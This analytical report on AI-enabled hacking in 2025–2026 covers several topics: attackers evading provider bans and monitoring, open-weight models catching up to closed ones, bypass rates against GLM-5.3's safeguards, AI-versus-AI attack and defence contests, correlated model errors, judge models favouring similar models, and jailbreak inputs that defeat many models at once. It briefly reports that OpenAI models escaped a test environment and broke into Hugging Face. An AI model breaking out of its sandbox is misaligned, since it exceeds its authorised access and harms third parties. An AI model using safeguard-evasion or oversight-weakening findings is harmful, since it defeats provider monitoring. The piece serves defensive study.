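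Attackers have also found ways to keep access to hosted models. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators can send it a new Gemini key while it is running. Revoking one key therefore disables the AI functions only until the operators supply another. QUIETVAULT instead uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords. Its requests presumably come from the victim's account, so the provider has no attacker's account to close.

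### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture than cases described individually, which tend to be the most striking. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

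Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. It added these components instead of multiplying them, so an account with working malware but no known victim could still receive a substantial score. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

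| Finding | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Used Claude Code | 80% |
| Used AI to develop malware | 67% |
| Used AI to disguise files or code | 65% |
| Used AI to move through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56% |

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method, since an attacker already inside a network can do more harm.

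The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It received the maximum risk score of 100 because it had built a system that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

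The main weakness of the analysis is that it includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it knew in enough detail. The rise in the high-risk share from 33% to 56% could therefore reflect better detection. Suppose that 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 50 of the high-risk attackers and 100 of the low-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts are high-risk. In the second half, it gets better at finding high-risk attackers and catches 125 of them, and again 100 low-risk ones. The share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered.

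The low figure for movement through networks is open to a similar objection, since attackers may do this work by hand or with a model that Anthropic cannot see. The analysis also treats each account as one attacker, although a group can use several. The analysis is good evidence of what Anthropic detects on Claude, but it cannot show how common AI-assisted hacking is or what share of attackers get caught.

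### Warnings to victims and other providers

The benefit of catching an attacker also depends on whom the provider tells. In the 2025 case, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but it did not say how many it warned or how soon after the break-ins. Its September 2026 report was more useful to outsiders because, for several groups, it listed technical traces such as internet addresses and domains, which any company can compare with its own logs. The lack of such traces was one of the main complaints about the earlier report.

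Other providers need warnings too, because a banned attacker can move to a rival's model. The hacktivist who used stolen keys already had software that checked findings from different AI models, and another group stole keys for several providers from one company. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but neither report specifies what it gave to competing providers. A provider can share the address of an attacker's server with little risk to innocent people. Sharing customers' names or conversations is harder to justify, especially if some bans are mistakes.

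Companies that investigate break-ins can catch attackers whom a model's provider would miss. Google has a security business as well as a model, so it can also detect attackers who don't use its model. In May it reported that criminals had planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw, using an exploit probably written with the help of an AI model. Google did not believe the model was Gemini. It worked with the software's maker to get the flaw disclosed, and may have prevented the attack.

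### Are attackers moving to open-weight models?

An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no records with a provider. When Google announced its discovery of the PROMPTSTEAL malware, Billy Leonard of its threat intelligence team told Axios that the company worried about hackers weakening the safeguards on downloaded models. PROMPTSTEAL shows that a state-backed group was willing to use an open-weight model, but nobody has published how many attackers have switched to such models.

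There is better evidence that many attackers still wanted hosted models well into 2026. In May, Google described attackers using middlemen and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models. Anthropic found a trade in stolen Claude keys and accounts. Criminals would have less reason to buy stolen access if a free model served them equally well. However, the cases in Anthropic's September report end in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so they provide little evidence of what attackers have done since.

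The lack of public evidence since then is also hard to interpret. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. Investigators can find traces of an attack on the victim's machines, but they may not be able to tell from them which model the attacker used. A shift to private models could therefore be well under way before anyone could measure it.

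### How far open-weight models trail

The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models was narrowing by mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer, found that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to analyse its intrusion, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 did relatively better on short tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks, which required planning and completing many steps.

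A gap measured in months can make the difference in ability look small. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with the best American ones. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

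GLM-5.3 then closed part of this gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model capable of serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox through flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its public code but not yet in users' browsers. For about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

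Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* contends that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. That is fair for abilities that open-weight models already have, but hosted models have also improved. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into the better-protected network in AISI's test, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to do. OpenAI released Astra in September, so Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap would put an open-weight equivalent around March or April 2027. That date assumes open-weight developers can match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

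Rival developers may be using hosted models to help their own models catch up. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. In the largest case, Anthropic counted nearly three million exchanges on the busiest day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, a provider that fails to detect this copying shortens the period in which it can monitor the most capable attackers.

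### Why better monitoring can drive attackers away

Testers switch off the safeguards on hosted models to measure their full ability, so the published gaps do not show which model is more useful to a criminal. A criminal usually faces those safeguards, and most of the hosted models in *CyberDualEval* declined every risky request. For an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards, an open-weight model may already be the better tool for writing exploits, even if it is months behind.

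Monitoring affects the choice in a similar way. Let h be the chance that an attack succeeds with a hosted model if the provider does nothing, o the chance that it succeeds with an open-weight model, and d the share of otherwise successful attacks that the provider stops. An attacker who chooses the better option then succeeds with probability

max(h × (1 − d), o)

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 50% with the hosted model (h) and 30% with an open-weight model (o). If the provider stops a fifth of the attacks, the attacker still has a 40% chance with the hosted model and no reason to switch. If it stops three fifths, the chance falls to 20% and the attacker does better by switching. Monitoring therefore cannot reduce this attacker's chance of success below 30%. The largest possible reduction is h − o, which is 20 percentage points here and would be five if the open-weight model improved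 to 45%.

Monitoring can be more effective against unskilled attackers, who are less likely to switch away from a monitored model. The records of the skilled groups that do switch would be the most valuable to investigators.

A provider that detects an attacker can close the account, which stops its model from helping but may send the attacker to a private model where nobody can follow the attack. It can also leave the account open for a few more days, which could reveal more victims and accomplices but would mean assisting a crime in progress. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, while it was still working out how far the attack had spread.

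## The same models attacking and defending in a security contest

Providers' records show how attackers use a model, but not how well the same model would have defended their victims. Researchers can compare the two roles directly by setting copies of one model against each other. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, did this with academic partners in *Cybersecurity AI*, published in October 2025.

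### The October 2025 contest

The researchers used Cyber Mayhem, a game run by the hacking-training company Hack The Box. Two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. For 15 minutes, each team tried to break into the other's machine while protecting its own. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags, which are hidden files that prove an intruder got in, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

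The 23 matches produced 46 attack attempts and 46 defence attempts. The researchers first counted a defence as successful if the agent patched at least one flaw, and then applied two stricter standards.

| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate | p-value against break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched a flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
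| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the chance of a gap at least this large if attack and defence had the same true success rate, and researchers usually call a gap significant when the value is below 0.05. Defenders did significantly better than attackers under the loosest standard for a successful defence. Their success rate fell slightly below the attackers' when they also had to keep their services running, and it fell further when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither of the last two gaps is significant.

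That result does not show that attack and defence were equally hard. There were so few matches that the 95% confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point advantage for defence to a 30-point advantage for attack. The two teams in a match also worked on copies of the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did, so the 46 attempts are weaker evidence than 46 unrelated ones would be. This also weakens the evidence for the significant result.

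Patching a flaw was a poor measure of defence, because it did not guarantee that attackers stayed out. In the match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the break-ins may have come before the patch, and an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find.

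Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In 10 of the other 11, the teams had equal attack scores, so the team with more points for keeping its services running won. Defenders often lost these points by changing settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login. A company would have the same problem if a hasty repair took its website offline. In a January 2026 sequel, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, giving a planning aid only to a team's attacker did not make up for its unaided defender.

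### Are language models better at defence by nature?

The researchers attribute the higher patching rate to how language models work. They argue that attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others, makes models good at recognising patterns and therefore at spotting flaws. They also argue that models are cautious judges and unoriginal attackers because they learn to predict likely text.

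The contest cannot support this explanation, because defenders had full control of their machine and could read its files, while attackers had only its network address. Human players would also have found patching easier than breaking in. The attacking agents had trouble with a standard tool for controlling a captured machine, and people had to steer them towards alternatives. The 15-minute limit made attacks with several steps hard to complete.

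A fairer test would have human teams play the same matches. If they also patched flaws about twice as often as they broke in, the rules of the game would explain the gap. Anyone who claims that models are better at defence would also have to explain why the advantage disappeared under the stricter standards.

Both roles also involve recognition and creation. An attacker has to recognise a flaw, and a defender has to write a working patch. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best model identified the type of flaw in 56.4% of cases. Patching was the hardest stage, with a best success rate of 23.4%. This fits the idea that models recognise flaws more easily than they write code, but not the idea that defence is easier for them than attack.

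Models also differ in what they do well. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last at detecting flaws but fourth at exploiting them. This would be surprising if all language models were inherently better at defence.

### Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.6

Hack The Box closed the game in June 2025, so researchers cannot replay the matches there with newer models. Sonnet 4's success rate is also a poor guide to what attackers can do today, because OpenAI's Astra models have since broken into AISI's better-protected test network.

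Alias Robotics has since run longer experiments with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let the model attack undefended networks and then added AI defenders. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags when there was no defender and none when a defending agent had administrator access to every machine. However, the defender had blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would not have counted as a successful defence under either of the October contest's stricter standards.

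The company then used two more realistic networks, one modelled on a technology firm and the other on a military exercise involving a hospital group and a government agency. The defender knew the layout, had the administrators' passwords and started 30 minutes early.

The attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines on the technology firm's undefended network in about four hours, but only six in 12 hours when Opus 4.6 defended it. The defender had changed the users' passwords, but the attacker found the new ones on the monitoring system, which had recorded them and still had its factory password. On the military network, the attacker captured every machine when there was no defender and none when Opus 4.6 defended. This comparison overstates the defender's success, because the undefended attack took about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended one ended after seven hours.

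Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that when both sides use the same models, any improvement in attack comes with an equal improvement in defence. This would be an important effect of sharing models, but their experiments do not test it, because Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. Testing it would require giving both sides a weaker model, then a stronger one, and checking whether the attacker's success rate stayed the same.

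A later experiment did vary the defender's model. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks on the same two networks. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays in its victims' systems for a long time.) The attacker was always Opus 4.6, imitating one of five state-backed groups. In ten runs the defender was also Opus 4.6, and in the other ten it was alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers to run on their own machines.

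The attacker won all ten runs on the technology firm's network, whichever model defended it. It won none on the military network, although it captured two machines there after one defender had stopped work. The defender's model did affect the damage on the firm's network, where the attacker captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did.

This difference does not show that sharing a model helps the defender, because alias2-mini is also weaker. To measure the effect of sharing, the researchers would need an unrelated defender about as capable as Opus 4.6.

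Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided who won, since the military network had internal barriers that kept intruders from spreading. But the firm's network also had many preset and reused passwords, and two networks are too few to separate the effect of the passwords from that of the layout. In eight of the ten runs on the firm's network, the attacker used preset passwords to take over the defender's tool for managing computers. Changing those passwords in advance would probably have helped the firm more than using a better model.

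### When one model family builds, defends and tests

A company can also use one model family to write its software, defend it and red-team it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that this can give false assurance, because a model tends to overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. If the model's tests find nothing, the company may conclude that its software is safe when the software only lacks flaws that the model can detect.

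Ghanem starts from older research on software reliability, which found that separate human teams make mistakes in the same places because some tasks are hard for everyone. Suppose, for example, that half of a company's programming tasks are routine and half are awkward.

| | Routine tasks | Awkward tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder leaves a flaw | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Tester misses a flaw that is there | 10% | 50% | 30% |
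| Flaw gets past both | 0.2% | 9% | 4.6% |

A company that knew only the averages would multiply 10% by 30% and expect flaws to get past both in 3% of tasks. The real figure is 4.6%, because the tester is weakest where the builder makes most of its mistakes. Ghanem writes this as

chance that a flaw escapes = builder's flaw rate × tester's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the builder and the tester tend to have trouble with the same tasks, and here it is 1.6 percentage points. Ghanem expects it to be larger when both are the same model, because they also share the training that makes some tasks hard.

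Shared blind spots also limit what a second tester can add. Suppose the software contains 100 flaws and the first tester finds 70. An identical second tester would find the same 70, while an unrelated one that finds only 40 could catch some that the first missed.

| Second tester | Flaws it finds alone | New flaws it adds | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30 |
| Identical to the first | 70 | 2 | 28 |
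| Weaker but independent | 40 | 12 | 18 |

The identical tester finds almost the same 70 flaws and adds two only because its results vary a little between runs. The independent tester finds 40% of any group of flaws, so it finds 12 of the 30 that the first tester missed, and the company gains more from it even though it is weaker. If the company treated the identical testers as independent, it would expect only 9 flaws to remain (30% of 30) when there are 28.

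To measure independence, Ghanem proposes testing the tester on two sets of known flaws, one made by the builder and one from other sources:

ρ = share of the builder's flaws that the tester misses / share of the other flaws that it misses

A ratio (ρ) of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the tester is unusually bad at finding this builder's mistakes. In the example with routine and awkward tasks, the tester misses 46% of the builder's flaws because nine tenths of them are in awkward code. If it misses 30% of flaws spread evenly over both kinds of code, ρ is 46/30, or about 1.5.

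A high ratio can have causes other than the shared model. The flaws from other sources may be easier to find, and any tester that struggles with awkward code would do worse on this builder's flaws. Ghanem's proposed experiment would help separate these explanations by comparing testers from the builder's model family, testers from other companies and tools that are not AI models. If all of them have a ratio of 1.5, the builder's flaws are probably harder to find. If only the testers from the builder's family do, shared blind spots are the likely cause.

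Ghanem has not run this experiment. The claim that one model family fails in the same places when it builds, defends and tests is still a hypothesis. Studies in which different models wrote the same programs support part of it, because the programs often failed on the same inputs.

Using another provider's model as the tester should help, but less than one might expect, because providers train on much of the same public code. Ghanem therefore wants companies to measure ρ for each type of flaw and to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. Tools that do not rely on a language model can be more independent. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program unusual inputs until the program crashes, but it will not detect a program that leaks data without crashing.

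None of these testers can correct a mistake in the specification, the description of what the software should do. If the specification lets every employee read the payroll, a program that does so passes its tests. Ghanem concludes that a person must remain responsible for the specification and be able to stop the system, but need not approve every action. Full automation can work well for narrower tasks. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software.

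A company that tests with only one model learns most about attacks by people using that model, because a criminal with a different model may find flaws that the company's model misses.

### The case for defenders running attack agents

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders must run attacking agents themselves. Skilled attackers used to be too scarce to spend time on small targets, but an AI agent can try thousands of them and make a profit even if it nearly always fails. For example, if an attack costs $2 and one in 1,000 brings in $5,000, a thousand attacks cost $2,000 and earn $5,000. If a human specialist charged $500 per target, the same attacks would cost $500,000.

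They think safeguards cannot stop this, because attackers can remove them from open-weight models. Defenders therefore need to know which flaws in their systems an agent could actually exploit, and how. They can learn this by having an agent attack a copy of the system, but not from a list of suspected flaws. They can then repair the most dangerous flaws first.

A tool built to find ways into a defender's systems could be just as useful to a criminal. Zhuo and colleagues accept that it would be hard to keep such agents in responsible hands. They propose that developers release stronger versions to fewer users, confine the agents to isolated and audited test networks, and turn their findings into patches and tests. Developers would also use the findings to train separate agents that can only defend, and release those instead.

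The plan conflicts with part of their own argument. When they explain why existing safeguards fail, they point out that restricted models can leak and that other developers can reproduce them. Both could happen to a restricted attack agent. They answer that attackers will develop such tools anyway, so defenders gain nothing by going without them.

That answer is convincing for models that attackers already have. A company that runs GLM-5.3 against a copy of its own network gives criminals no new ability. The answer is weaker for the new, specially trained attack agents that Zhuo and colleagues also want. If one of these were better than anything criminals have, a leak would help them, and the risk would be worthwhile only if defenders had repaired a great many flaws beforehand.

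An attack agent can also do damage without being stolen, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Ghanem would let agents run exploits without approval for each step only on an isolated copy of a system, with outgoing network traffic blocked and someone able to stop the agents. On live systems, a person would have to approve each action against a named target.

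For the reasons Ghanem gives, a company would also learn more from an attack agent based on a different model from the one that wrote its software, preferably a model that criminals can get.

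## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Ghanem's concern about a company that builds and tests its software with a single model also applies to whole economies, and security specialists raised it long before companies used language models. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere. In a passage reproduced in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), they urged society to depend less on one vendor's operating system, so that nobody could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow".

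In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any popular system attracts attackers, so Windows' rivals would also become targets if more people used them. He was probably right about where attackers would go, but diversity would still limit how many computers a single flaw could affect. If five systems each had a fifth of the market, a flaw in one would reach only a fifth of the computers, even if attackers studied all five.

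Monoculture can do harm even without an attacker, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, and the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on it. If that firm made its own ranking, it might spot a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under conditions that some standard ranking models meet, there is always a more accurate algorithm that leads both firms to hire worse people on average, however good their own judgement is. Each firm does better to use the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used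 it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

The theorem does not apply directly to filters, because they do not compete for messages as firms compete for applicants. But companies that buy filters face a similar conflict. Each company benefits from choosing the most accurate filter, and none is charged for the extra risk that arises when they all choose the same one. This is one reason bank supervisors worry about dependence on a few AI providers.

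### One shared filter or ten separate ones

Suppose ten companies filter incoming messages for scams, and each filter misses 5% of the versions of a scam message that an attacker tries. If all ten companies use the same filter, the attacker needs to try 1/0.05 = 20 versions on average to find one that gets through, and that version then works against all ten. If the filters are unrelated and the attacker works on them one at a time, the attacker needs about 20 versions for each filter, or 200 in all.

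An attacker facing unrelated filters could write fewer versions by sending each new one to every company that has not yet let one through. The attacker would then need only about 58 versions, but would still make 200 deliveries, and every failed delivery might alert somebody. An attacker who can rent the model behind a shared filter may be able to make the 20 attempts in private, so that the companies see only the version that works.

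A scammer who sends messages blindly gains nothing from a shared filter. Twenty different messages sent to all ten companies get through ten times in total, on average, whether the companies share a filter or use different ones. With a shared filter, the successes come in bunches, because a message that gets past one company's filter gets past them all. The scammer benefits only by learning which message worked and using it again.

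An advantage of sharing is that one repair fixes all ten filters, whereas unrelated filters each need their own repair, and some companies have nobody to make it.

| | One shared filter | Ten unrelated filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to beat all ten | 20 | 200 |
| Repairs needed afterwards | 1 | 10 |
| Attempts for each repair | 20 | 20 |

After each repair, the attacker therefore needs 20 new attempts whether or not the companies share a filter. Sharing changes how many companies a successful message exposes, and for how long. Suppose a company takes an average of ten days to notice that a scam is getting through. With unrelated filters, a successful message exposes one company for ten days. With a shared filter, it exposes all ten, but the provider can act as soon as any of them reports it. If the companies notice independently and each has the same chance of noticing on any given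 day, the first report comes after about one day. Ten companies are then exposed for one day each, which is ten company-days, the same total as with unrelated filters.

The shared filter does worse once repair time is counted. If a repair takes two days, the total rises to 12 company-days with unrelated filters and to 30 with a shared one. To match the total of 12, the shared filter's provider would have to finish its repair in about five hours.

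That is a demanding standard, but sharing a filter looks better when some of the companies are bad at noticing attacks. A company that never notices the scam stays exposed indefinitely if it has its own filter. With a shared filter, it is protected once a better-staffed company reports the scam and the filter is repaired. A provider that can see messages to all ten companies might also notice the scam before any of them does. But the repair has to correct the underlying weakness, because if it blocks only that one message, the attacker may soon find another that exploits the same weakness.

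### How often models make the same mistakes

Real filters are somewhere between identical and unrelated, and tests with ordinary questions give some idea of how similar they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong.

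| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

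Random guessing is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same error. Accurate models would do this most often, which could partly explain why their errors seem to agree more.

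Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a model drawn at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some agreement among the firms is desirable, since a badly qualified applicant should do poorly everywhere. But 20 separate decisions can give applicants little protection when similar models make them.

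For a filter that answers only "scam" or "harmless", the agreement rate is useless, because two such filters that are both wrong have always given the same answer. What matters is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. Applied to two scam filters, it is

share of scams that get past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

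Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of scams that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 1 if the filters are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, in which case only the first term remains.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two filters that each miss 5% of scams had the same correlations, an attacker would need this many attempts to find a message that gets past both:

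| Second filter | Correlation | Scams that get past both | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 2.0% | 51 |
| Different family | 0.26 | 1.5% | 67 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.25% | 400 |

A message that fools one filter would also fool a second filter from a different family about 30% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were unrelated. An attacker would therefore need only 67 attempts to get past both, instead of 400. The table is only a rough guide, because Gorbett and colleagues studied plain factual claims, not scams, and calculated these correlations from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers.

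In their own tests, pairing models from different families brought hardly any benefit. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The models made many more errors than the filters in the example, so much of the overlap would have occurred even if their errors were uncorrelated. Correlation matters more for more accurate filters.

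Accuracy can still matter more than variety. Suppose a company that already has one filter can add either a model from another family that misses 5% of scams or one from the same family that misses only 2%. With the more accurate model, an attacker would need about 83 attempts on average to get a scam through, compared with 67 with the model from another family, even though the more accurate model's misses are more correlated with the first filter's (0.36).

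A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. This check found between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data and method. It cannot find errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

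### Why more models add less than expected

Adding a third or a tenth model helps less than the correlations between pairs suggest, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve a problem that all of them got wrong. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a few may reflect errors in the answer key.

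Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar conclusion about panels that decide by majority. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If n models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

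However, a security filter can block a message if any of its models flags it, instead of deciding by majority. Only one model then has to detect the scam, but the filter will also raise more false alarms. If two models each flag 1% of legitimate messages, the filter could block up to 2% of them.

### When one model judges another's text

A model that assesses text may be too generous to text from a similar model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for marking other models. This method overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company as the first model, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

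*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied this effect with nine judges and 39 models. The judges had to decide, without an answer key, whether each model's answers were right. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

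In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only with multiple-choice questions and that they have not shown that a model's similarity to the judge causes its higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

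Evidence that models favour their own writing is weaker than it first seemed. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier work in which leading models recognised their own output and rated it more highly. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate bias from quality, because a strong model that always chooses its own answer over a much weaker model's may be right every time.

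Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues to separate models' preference for their own text from a general preference for model-written text. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between the models' descriptions and ones written by people. They chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true effect may be zero. The general preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time.

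If filters behave the same way, a scammer gains by writing with almost any AI model, whether or not the filter uses the same one. But the models in this experiment are old, and choosing an attractive product description is a different task from detecting a lie.

### Inputs that defeat several models at once

Ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that a model handles badly. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a way to measure how far a group of models shares such weaknesses:

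systemic adversarial robustness = fewest distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models / number of models in the group

For a group of ten models, the measure is 0.1 if an attacker can defeat them all with one input, and 1 if each model requires a different input. A low value therefore indicates a monoculture, even if each model is hard to defeat on its own.

The researchers used the measure to study distillation, which means training a model on answers that another model, the teacher, has written. They began with a group of eight models from five developers and another of six, five of them versions of Qwen and one of Llama. They compared the original models with versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained further on answers from Claude Opus. An input defeated a model if it produced a harmful answer to a request that the model should have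 refused. These are the mean numbers of inputs needed to defeat every model in each group:

| | Group of eight | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus's answers | 3.82 | 1.73 |

The measure divided by group size fell from 0.68 to 0.48 for the eight models and from 0.54 to 0.29 for the six. Defeating only half of the eight models took 2.0 inputs at first and 1.4 after both rounds of training.

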